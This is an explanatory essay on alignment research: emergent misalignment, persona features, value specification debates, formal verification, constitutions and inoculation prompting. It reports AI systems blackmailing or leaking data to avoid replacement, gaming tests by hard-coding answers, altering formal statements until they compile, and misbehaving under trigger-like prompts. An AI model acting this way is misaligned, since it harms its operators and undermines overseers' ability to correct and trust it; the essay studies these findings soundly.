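A popular explanation is that pretraining gives a model representations of many kinds of character, and that harmful examples make a harmful character more active. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI first showed that emergent misalignment does not require training on code. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Bad advice in any of these subjects caused broad misalignment, while good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

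They then looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after the harmful training, and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. Ten strongly affected misalignment, and a "toxic persona" feature had the largest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

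This is causal evidence, and it extends beyond GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

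Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before the harmful training starts. He had the untouched model read the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in internal activity gave a small set of directions, largely shared between four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size changed nothing. Adding the original directions to the untouched model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, which may explain part of the reduction in misaligned answers.

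Fine-tuning might instead erase some of the model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues found a hint of this with chemistry answers written by people on a public forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues saw just as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. They also reversed the effect of insecure code with only about 200 benign examples, which suggests that the model had not lost its earlier behaviour.

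### Why the broad rule wins

None of this explains why the harmful behavior spreads beyond code. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by its efficiency and stability. Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments also suggest that the general solution is easier to reach. Broad misalignment appeared even though the model received only a score for each answer, which carries far less information than thousands of written examples. A rule that a model can learn from so little information is probably one it already represents.

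Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution by training a model on risky financial advice and varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. No run that fitted the advice as well as the others behaved clearly better elsewhere. They varied only this schedule, so a different method might find solutions they missed.

The broad rule isn't always harmful. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* describes a later 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds. The model then behaved more generally as if it lived in the 19th century. The old bird names fit both "use old names for birds" and "answer as a person of that time would".

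Wen and colleagues tested a similar effect in prompts. They listed about a hundred facts about a person, such as a dog called Blondi and the alias "Wolf". Each was harmless on its own, but together they fitted Adolf Hitler. From 2 trillion tokens of training onwards, the larger OLMo 3 gave his name about 90% of the time. Its accuracy on questions that needed a further step, such as the name of his doctor, varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. The model could therefore identify the character without being able to answer consistently as him.

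### Can anyone predict the winner?

Training appears to have given both the CoinRun agent and the insecure-code model whichever rule was easiest for that particular learner, though their mistakes seem opposite. The CoinRun agent learned a rule tied to an accident of its training levels, while the insecure-code model learned one that applied far beyond its training topic. Moving right is easier to learn than recognising a coin for a network that starts from nothing. The insecure-code model had already been trained on many stories about villains, so it could reuse the concept of a bad character, whereas "bad, but only about code" needs an extra condition.

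The concept that is easiest for a model to learn is simpler to identify after training than before. Langosco and colleagues expect a model to learn a proxy instead of the real goal if the proxy uses simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. They suggest that more frequent feedback explains the behavior of an agent that had to collect keys to open chests. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, it routinely gathered all of them before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account shows only that either goal could emerge, not which one will.

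Predictions are better for fine-tuned language models, at least for how far a behaviour will spread. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before the harmful training, and used it to predict how harmful the model's answer to each question would be afterwards. These predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a behaviour spreads less if the model learned it in a context far from its default character. This finding can be used to rank training contexts by expected spread, but not to predict a rate.

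Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, do predict rates. They trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. If p is the rate in the training subject and q the rate in another subject, the results roughly follow

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.8. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would then give unsafe advice about home repairs 31% of the time. At 90% for medicine, the figure for home repairs would be 70%. If β were only 0.4, it would be just over 50%.

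For each pair of subjects, one line fitted all five models well. It was less accurate for a model left out of the fitting, typically explaining 67% of the variation for unsafe answers and 94% for flattery.

Ordinary training settings mostly moved a model along its line. In the model examined most closely, changing the weight decay shifted β by at most 0.13, so a setting that reduced the spread did so mainly by weakening the lesson. Training only the last three layers lowered β by a median of 0.28 for unsafe answers, which shows that narrower solutions exist, although ordinary training tends not to reach them. Flattery spread to other subjects almost one for one whichever layers were trained.

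Developers can use such a line only if they already know which behaviour to look for and have measured it in both subjects on other models. Someone who knew only that a training set contained old bird names could not have used the line to predict that the model would behave as if it lived in the 19th century.

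## If a model already has the concept, are a few examples enough to point to it?

Training on insecure code could make a harmful character more active because pretraining had already given the model that character. The same might be true of concepts that developers want. If a model already has a concept of honesty, examples of honest answers only have to pick it out from the model's other concepts. The dispute about whether examples can do this began two decades before ChatGPT, with a proposal to teach machines to recognise happiness.

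### Smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected controlling intelligent machines with fixed laws, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. He suggested that fairly simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

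In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognizes faces better than humans do and that no smiley face would fool. His published *Reply to AIRisk* called the scenario contradictory because it needs an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

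Yudkowsky (2006) replied that classifying pictures is harder than telling them apart. Two different pictures are trivial to tell apart because their pixels differ, but nothing in a picture marks it as a positive example. Suppose the training set has three smiles labeled "yes", and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labeled "no". The machine is then shown a fourth smile, a galaxy and a molecular smiley face. The training labels fit both a rule that accepts only the smile and a rule that also accepts the smiley face. A machine could therefore detect every difference between a molecular smiley face and a human smile and still classify both as smiles.

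In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky expanded this with a story he had heard in several versions but could not trace to a source. Researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it classifies 100 new photographs perfectly. In the army's tests, it does no better than chance. The tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days and the forest photographs on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Hibbard complained that he had never proposed a network like this. Yudkowsky thought a planet-sized network would have made the same mistake with the same examples.

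The essay also argues that the boundary of a concept depends on what people want it for. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but someone who wants an AI to make people happy would not want it to count painted smiles. New technology can also raise questions that no earlier example covers. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether it is murder to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage, because nobody then had to consider the question.

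The proposal would have failed even if the machine had learned the concept of a human smile perfectly, because a machine that valued smiles could fix people's faces in a permanent one. The examples would have conveyed exactly the concept the developers intended, but the developers would have chosen the wrong concept.

Hibbard had already changed his proposal in 2004. In the new version, the machine would keep learning to recognise happiness, and people's agreement would reinforce what it learned. Yudkowsky answered that tiny speakers saying "Yes! Good job!" might then count as agreement.

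By 2012 the argument had moved from what a machine could recognize to what would motivate it. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute where Yudkowsky worked, largely agreed, but replied that "capability does not imply motivation".

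### Having a concept and acting on it

Language models have since weakened part of Yudkowsky's argument. When a critic asked one about the molecular smiley face, it classified the case as people would. Critics also point out that networks trained on records of chess games can now play well, although *Magical Categories* mocked the idea of getting a good chess program by training a network on winning and losing games. They think Yudkowsky gave too much weight to the number of possible concepts and too little to the biases that lead learners to sensible ones.

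How much this settles depends on which of three claims is in dispute:

- The model represents the concept, meaning that something in its internal activity tracks it.
- The model can apply the concept when someone asks about a case.
- The concept governs what the model does, even when nobody mentions it and a different concept would favour a different action.

A correct answer about the smiley face is direct evidence that the model can apply the concept, and fairly good evidence that the model represents it. It is very weak evidence about what the model would do if it could fill a galaxy with smiley faces, because a model whose only goal was its raters' approval would give the same answer.

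Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, makes a more careful case. He says Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had described two difficulties, which were obtaining a usable function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does and making an AI pursue what that function favours. He argues that GPT-4 comes close to providing the function, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

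Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He wrote that the hard part was getting a concept into an AI's preferences. He made the same point in a note he added in 2024 to an older essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, writing that the complexity of human values matters because of what an AI would have to want, and has no bearing on what it could understand.

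Barnett is partly right about the history. *Magical Categories* describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", and language models have made that easier. But the recogniser in Hibbard's proposal also supplied the reward. If it accepted smiley faces as happiness, the larger machine would still be rewarded for them, even if it understood happiness better than the recogniser did.

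In the discussion of Barnett's post, one participant summed up the optimistic view as the idea that a very short instruction, "ask GPT what's good", could now point to human values. Another answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. Defenders replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. That is an advantage, but the system still has to act on the model's answer.

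Barnett points out that GPT-4 generally does what users intend, which is some evidence about what governs its behaviour. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he grants that it might only be predicting human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its training has generalised well. However, a model that had learned to do what raters approve of would behave nearly the same way in ordinary use.

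An experiment by Højmark and colleagues separated the two concepts. Whether a late checkpoint of o3 kept its promise depended mostly on what it believed its grader rewarded, though the model presumably understood what a promise was equally well in both conditions.

### Examples as evidence about a concept

A model can use examples either through fine-tuning, which changes its weights, or through in-context learning, where it picks up the task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. An influential explanation treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference about which of the model's existing concepts the examples came from.

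Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied this with artificial text in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They generated the text with hidden Markov models, which move at random between unseen states that each make certain words likely. A "concept" determines how likely each move is. The training text consisted of 1,000 documents (about 10 million tokens in total), each generated from one of five concepts. A network could therefore predict the next word better by inferring which concept had generated the document.

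At test time, the prompt joined several short examples of one concept. No training document looked like this, because the jumps between examples were unnatural. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a predictor can still infer the shared concept. Small transformers trained on the documents also learned from such prompts.

If x is the prompt, y the continuation and c a concept, the model's prediction is a weighted average over concepts:

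p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c) × p(c | x)

By Bayes' rule, the weight p(c | x) is proportional to p(c) × p(x | c).

A handful of examples can be enough to identify one concept among a thousand. Suppose a model has 1,000 concepts with equal priors. The intended concept gives the answer in each example a probability of 0.8, and each of the others gives it 0.2. Each example then multiplies the odds of the intended concept against any other by four. After five examples the intended concept has a probability of about 51%, and after ten it has 99.9%.

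But suppose the intended concept is "the true answer", and another concept, "the answer a rater would approve", also gives every example a probability of 0.8. After ten examples the two concepts have about 50% each, and after ten thousand they still do. If the second concept had started with three times the prior probability of the first, it would keep a 75% share. Pretraining makes it much faster to eliminate concepts that disagree with the examples, but the examples still can't distinguish between concepts that agree on all of them, so the choice between those concepts depends on the prior.

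### Do models really learn from prompts this way?

Xie and colleagues' small networks reproduced several oddities of large language models. Bigger networks learned better from prompts even when they were no better at predicting the training text. The order of the examples affected how well the networks did, and sometimes a prompt with no examples worked better than one with a few.

The effect of order is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian account. An ideal Bayesian learner that treats the examples as independent reaches the same conclusion in any order, because it multiplies the same probabilities. The title of a later paper, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), suggests a compromise in which models behave like Bayesian learners on average but not in each case.

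Stanford AI Lab describes in-context learning as "locating" a concept that the model acquired in pretraining. In supporting experiments, replacing the correct answers in a prompt with random ones reduced performance surprisingly little. The kinds of input, the set of possible answers and the format were apparently enough for the models to recognise a familiar task. This explains why a few examples can help a lot, but it is a problem for anyone trying to convey a fine distinction. An example conveys the developer's judgement through its answer, and whether the answers were correct made little difference in these experiments. The models date from the GPT-3 era, so newer ones may be more sensitive to the answers.

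Other researchers have tested the account with mathematical functions. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2024) describes work in which transformers train on sequences of input-output pairs from one family of functions, such as linear functions. Given pairs from a new function in the family, the transformers usually predict the output for the next input correctly. They can therefore do more than retrieve an answer from a fixed list, although they had seen the family in training.

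*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy settings to large models. It also applies the account to activation steering, in which researchers change a model's internal activity directly, as when they strengthened the "toxic persona" feature.

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) compared language models with people on a rule-learning task. The language models matched human behaviour at least as well as the best previous models, which used Bayesian inference over rules built from simple logical parts, but they made different predictions about which rules people infer. So a language model can give much the same answers as a Bayesian rule learner while inferring different rules. A match on the examples is therefore not enough to show that a model and a person have the same concept.

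Even if Bayesian inference perfectly explained how models respond to prompts, it might not explain what happens when developers change a model's weights, which is how they mostly shape its lasting behaviour. The results on emergent misalignment suggest that fine-tuning also selects concepts the model already has, but nobody has shown that this selection follows Bayes' rule.

### Natural abstractions

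Optimists have a reason to expect a capable model to already have the right concepts. In the comments on *Magical Categories*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued that intelligence requires being able to form deep and reliable abstractions. He wrote that a superintelligence might fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it had confused smiling faces with happy people.

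The researcher John Wentworth later developed a similar idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. For example, a gas contains a huge number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure summarise nearly everything about them that affects distant objects. If much of the world can be summarised like this, different learners should form many of the same summaries, and human words such as "tree" should mostly name concepts that an AI would also form.

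The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that natural selection could not make humans care about genetic fitness for its own sake, because for most of their history they had no concept of it. A language model learns what people mean by "honest" and "helpful" early in its development, so training can use those concepts. He grants that a model can know what a word means without being motivated by it, but thinks that having the concept early makes it more likely to shape the model's motives.

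The hypothesis is most convincing for physical things. Yudkowsky called the intended category of smiles "unnatural" because its boundary depends on a complicated set of human values and would be hard to find without them. Models trained on human writing can get around this because people write constantly about what they value. In reply to Barnett, Yudkowsky objected that the concepts most useful for safety, such as an AI's willingness to accept correction, are missing from that writing because they are not part of everyday human life. Another participant answered that people do discuss those ideas. Such discussion may well be enough for a model to represent an idea, but there are far fewer examples of anyone acting on it.

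### Raters are part of the world too

Small fine-tuning sets can have large effects. For example, Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment with a few hundred benign examples. Those examples probably only had to make an existing pattern dominant again.

A pessimist can accept all this and still doubt that the examples pick out the right concept. Suppose an AI has built a detailed model of the world without any labels. People show it a few examples of human values being satisfied, and it tries to bring about more of whatever the examples have in common. Its world model contains "people are flourishing", but it also contains the people who chose the examples. "Things these people would choose as examples" fits every example, including any chosen by mistake. In that sense it is the true explanation of the training set, and a more capable model is more likely to find it.

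This is the human simulator's advantage again, and natural abstractions don't remove it. Raters and their habits are a stable part of the world, so "what raters approve" may be as natural a concept as "true". One participant in the discussion of Barnett's post said that once a model can represent almost anything, the complexity of human values on their own matters less than which of the goals that do well in training is simplest to point to within the model.

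A common method of training assistants gives the approval concept a further advantage. Developers start from a pretrained language model, train it to predict which answers raters prefer, and use its predictions as the reward for the assistant. This reward model should retain most of what the language model had learned about honesty and happiness. But its training examples are raters' choices, so where raters reliably prefer a pleasant falsehood, the most accurate prediction is that they will choose the falsehood.

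### Is a nearly right concept good enough?

Carlsmith doubts that an AI needs exactly the right concept. He imagines one AI motivated by honesty and another motivated by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that produces the same behaviour in training. The second AI will be less predictable in unfamiliar cases, but it might still behave honestly in all the ones it meets. Two people can also disagree about whether a strange hypothetical counts as lying and still trust each other not to lie in practice.

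He compares this with image classifiers. They make some mistakes no person would make, especially on pictures altered to fool them, but they still recognise most new photographs of cats. If we should expect failure whenever other rules also fit the training data, these classifiers should do much worse than they do.

The usual reply is that a strong optimiser selects cases rather than encountering them at random. Suppose honesty and schmonesty disagree about one action in 1,000. An AI that judges actions as they come up will be wrong 0.1% of the time. But suppose it compares 10,000 randomly generated actions and picks the one with the highest schmonesty score, and that the actions on which the concepts disagree score highest. There is a 99.995% chance that the 10,000 include at least one of these, so the AI will almost always choose wrongly.

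Carlsmith accepts that maximising a concept tests it more severely than classifying with it. Image generators produce reasonable pictures when asked for the most cat-like image, but he thinks a better test would search directly for the input that a network scores as most cat-like, which might look very different. A model's sensible answer to a question about a concept is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the model optimised for that concept.

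He responds that honesty should act as a filter. A person who refuses to lie rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining actions for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action. An AI that used schmonesty this way would not search for extreme cases of it. Even if it did, the most "schmonest" action might be odd without being an attempt to seize power.

This helps, but the AI's other goals can still lead it to lies that the filter misses. Suppose 10,000 different lies would help an AI make money, and its filter misses one in 1,000. About ten lies get through, and the AI needs only one. Carlsmith recognises this problem, known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor". He says it would affect even an AI with a perfectly human concept of honesty, because the AI could look for harmful plans that involve no lies. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, whose developers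 can also limit the harmful options open to them, but he calls the situation "extremely scary" when a superintelligence has strange motives.

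## Can the concept be stated instead of shown?

Developers can state the concept they have in mind instead of relying on examples. The short sentence "No number in the list exceeds the result" covers every list, including those that no test contains. Developers can have a program enforce such a statement on a model's output, put it in the text that the model trains on, or use it to write and mark the training examples. Enforcing it with a program works even if the model doesn't understand the statement.

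### Every list at once

The specification of the largest-number function excludes empty lists and requires that the result be in the list and that no number in the list exceed it. One program that meets this specification sets "best" to the first number, goes through the rest in order, and replaces "best" whenever it finds a larger number.

To prove the program correct, the programmer adds an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here the invariant is that "best" is one of the numbers examined so far and none of them exceeds it. In a language such as Dafny, a built-in verifier then checks three things:

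1. The invariant is true at the start, when the program has examined only the first number.
2. Each step preserves it. If the next number is larger than "best", it becomes the new "best", and nothing examined so far exceeds it. Otherwise "best" stays as it was, and the next number doesn't exceed it.
3. At the end the program has examined the whole list, so the invariant now says what the specification requires.

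These checks cover lists of every length, which no finite set of tests can do.

Both requirements on the result are necessary. Without "the result is in the list", a program could add up all the numbers, ignoring minus signs, and return 13 for [4,9]. Without "no number exceeds the result", it could return the last element. Together they allow only one answer. If a and b both met them, both would be in the list, so neither could exceed the other and they would be equal. This assumes that any two elements can be compared, so it fails for lists that contain the value NaN ("not a number").

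Proof checkers such as Lean do the same for mathematics. Given a statement and a proposed proof, Lean checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof. If the checker is sound, it never accepts a faulty proof. So a computer can apply the concept "proof of this statement" to any case, although somebody still has to find the proof. Epoch AI built a benchmark on this, in which a model must prove or disprove a conjecture stated in Lean.

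A model can be trained on only finitely many of the checker's verdicts, so it may still learn something narrower than "valid proof", but users can run the checker on every new output.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Checking a statement doesn't show whether it is what anyone wanted. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain only elements that are in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also needed to require that every element in both lists be in the result.

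An automated method found this fault by using examples to test the specification. A good specification should accept each correct input-output pair and reject the pair when its output is changed to a wrong one. For the largest-number function, the input [1,8,2] with the output 8 should pass, and the same input with 9 should fail. A specification that omits "the result is in the list" accepts both. Lahiri argues that only the user can finally decide whether a specification is right. Examples are therefore still useful, but they are now used to expose mistakes in a few lines of logic.

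Some mistakes come from describing a method instead of a requirement. *AuXSpec* (2026), a system that writes specifications in Lean, has the rule "Specify the what, never the how". It illustrates the rule with two specifications of a set's least element. The one that follows the rule requires the result to be in the set and nothing in the set to be smaller. The other requires the result to equal the output of Lean's built-in greatest-lower-bound operation. For an empty set of natural numbers, that operation returns 0 by convention, so the second specification wrongly accepts 0 as the set's least element.

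Mathematicians make similar omissions. "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum" is true only if the set isn't empty. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a Lean version that omits this condition and still compiles, because a statement only has to be well formed to compile. That version is false, so nobody can prove it. A trivially true version is more dangerous, because its proof will pass and people may cite it as the real theorem.

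Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often this happens. They had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. For an agent built on GPT-5.2 with access to the compiler's error messages, 87.2% of the translations compiled, but only 57.7% of the 227 both compiled and were accepted as faithful by two AI judges. Human reviewers checked the 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. At least 27% of the translations that compiled therefore differed in meaning from the originals.

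In one case, the textbook's claim was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions but doesn't contain the identity.

When the agent could see the compiler's messages, the share of its statements that compiled rose by 49 percentage points, but nearly half of that gain came from statements the judges rejected. Compiling had become a proxy for correctness, and the agent revised its statements until they compiled, sometimes changing their meaning.

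Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements without tools, and GPT-5.2, as the judge, rejected 54 of their translations. A further review, in which Opus 5.5 took part, classed only four of those as translation errors and attributed the rest to the judge or to defects in the textbook statements. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, so the true error rate is unknown. Zhang and colleagues explain why rejections become less informative as models improve. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of good translations and 10% of bad ones. If 30% of a system's translations are bad, 79% of the rejections are real errors, but if only 1% are bad, that share falls to 8%.

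Translators also tend to repair mistakes they should preserve. In a test of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, experts found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the student's mistake kept the Lean statement from compiling, and the system corrected the mistake. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this silent correction. In its example, an invalid step assumes that 3ˣ = 5, and the translator makes x a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so anything follows from it, and the invalid step becomes a true statement.

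Sometimes the original wording is at fault. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a conjecture listed as Erdős problem 124. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether the proof was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to check that the formal statement was correct. *Formal Conjectures*, a Google DeepMind collection of problems stated in Lean, relies mainly on careful human review to check its statements.

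### Learning a procedure from its text

A description in training text has no checker behind it. The model has to turn the words into behaviour.

*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can do this with short, randomly generated Python functions. The researchers first trained the model on the code of 100 functions, along with 30 worked examples of each, showing an input and its output. They then trained it on the code of 100 new functions, with no worked examples. After training, they asked for the new functions' outputs on particular inputs, without showing the code again.

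After both stages, Qwen3-14B, an open model with about 14 billion parameters, gave the right output 37% of the time on average. Either stage alone achieved little or nothing. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on worked examples of a new function instead of its code. One piece of code, which the model read five times, was as effective as up to 100 worked examples. These other copies had also been through the first stage, so the figure doesn't count the training that stage requires, which is worthwhile only if there are many new functions to learn.

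The method has other limits. Models did better when the code was in the prompt than when they had seen it only in training. They learned less from descriptions in ordinary English than from code, though the gap was smaller for larger models. The method also required introducing the code with varied wording.

An experiment with ciphers is more relevant to underdetermination. Each cipher shifted letters along the alphabet by some number of places, and the worked examples mostly used a few common shifts. GPT-4o trained on those examples did worse on the other shifts. When it learned from the cipher's code, its performance varied much less with the shift. It did best with both the code and the examples. The code contained the general rule, and the examples gave practice in applying it.

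Training on the code doesn't directly reward the model for following it. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the code's text, so a model could learn to recite a function perfectly and never run it. The first stage connected the text to the behaviour through examples of code and what it does.

### From written principles to reasons

Developers of AI assistants also write down how they want a model to behave. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model criticised and revised its own answers according to a list of principles. A model also used the principles to choose the better of two answers, a task previously done by human raters. Anthropic described this as giving a model explicit values instead of values implied by large-scale human feedback. But the principles mostly reached the trained model indirectly, through the examples and choices they had helped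 to produce.

In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, developers put the relevant safety rules in a model's prompt, and the model reasons about them before answering. The developers then remove the rules and fine-tune the model on its reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.

Both companies now maintain long public documents. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents an update to the version first published in May 2024, and its researchers test models with prompts aimed at particular clauses. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that the earlier version had focused on explicit principles and guardrails rather than judgement in context. Anthropic wrote the new one mainly for Claude to read, and wants all other training to be consistent with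 its letter and spirit. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether such a document can determine what examples teach. They fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on the same chats, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. Before the fine-tuning, one copy was trained on invented documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American values. Afterwards, the first copy favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American political positions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect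 than training on both the documents and the chats.

They then used the method on a more serious problem. In the test, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The training examples were ordinary conversations.

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
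| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning, modelled on deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the principles, then examples | 5% | 7% |

With far more examples, the second method caught up on Qwen3-32B. Li and colleagues also compared a document that only listed five rules with two longer versions, one adding reasons for the rules and the other adding detailed subrules. Both additions reduced harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harm in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules, and 2% with reasons.

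Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a similar difference between actions and reasons in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI turned down a chance to advance its goal by doing something unethical. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the tests were very similar to the training transcripts. It fell to about 3% when the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice. Repeating some of these comparisons with equal numbers of transcripts gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

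A refusal fits many rules, including "ignore this kind of opportunity" and "do nothing unusual", but it fits fewer when the reasons are given. A refusal with reasons is still an example, and the better responses may also have differed in other ways.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

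Other laboratories have had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well. The effect was weaker in tests less like the documents, and further training in reasoning largely removed it. This result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's, because the documents described fictional scenarios rather than the principles OpenAI wants its own models to follow, and the model had no safety training afterwards. Google DeepMind improved Gemini 3 Flash's results on most of its tests, but only after weeks of failures. Its early models could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

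### The same examples with a different instruction

An instruction attached to the examples can also change what they teach. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned to do both. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction mentioned capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

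Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does less to change the model's general behaviour. The model already follows the rule "speak Spanish when told to", and that rule explains the examples just as well as "always speak Spanish" does. The same idea may explain why training on insecure code did less harm when the user in the examples requested the code for a security course.

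Developers can use this when they know that their examples are flawed. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. When the training prompts told the model to write code that works only on the given test, it later wrote more correct programs and gamed fewer tests than when they didn't. Unrelated instructions worked much less well.

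Small changes in wording can make a large difference. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well for reducing flattery, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

The unwanted behaviour may also remain. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that models trained this way behaved well on standard questions but badly when the prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The same was true of GPT-4.1 trained on the security-course examples, a model that had looked safe in the original study. Training a model on its own outputs, or including its reasoning, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

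In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers marked the bad examples with an invented word for a special environment. Prompts that denied being in that environment often still triggered the bad behaviour, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that best revive such behaviour produce internal activity most like the original instruction's. The instruction had ruled out "always misbehave", but the examples also fitted "misbehave when the prompt looks like this".

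### Words learned from examples

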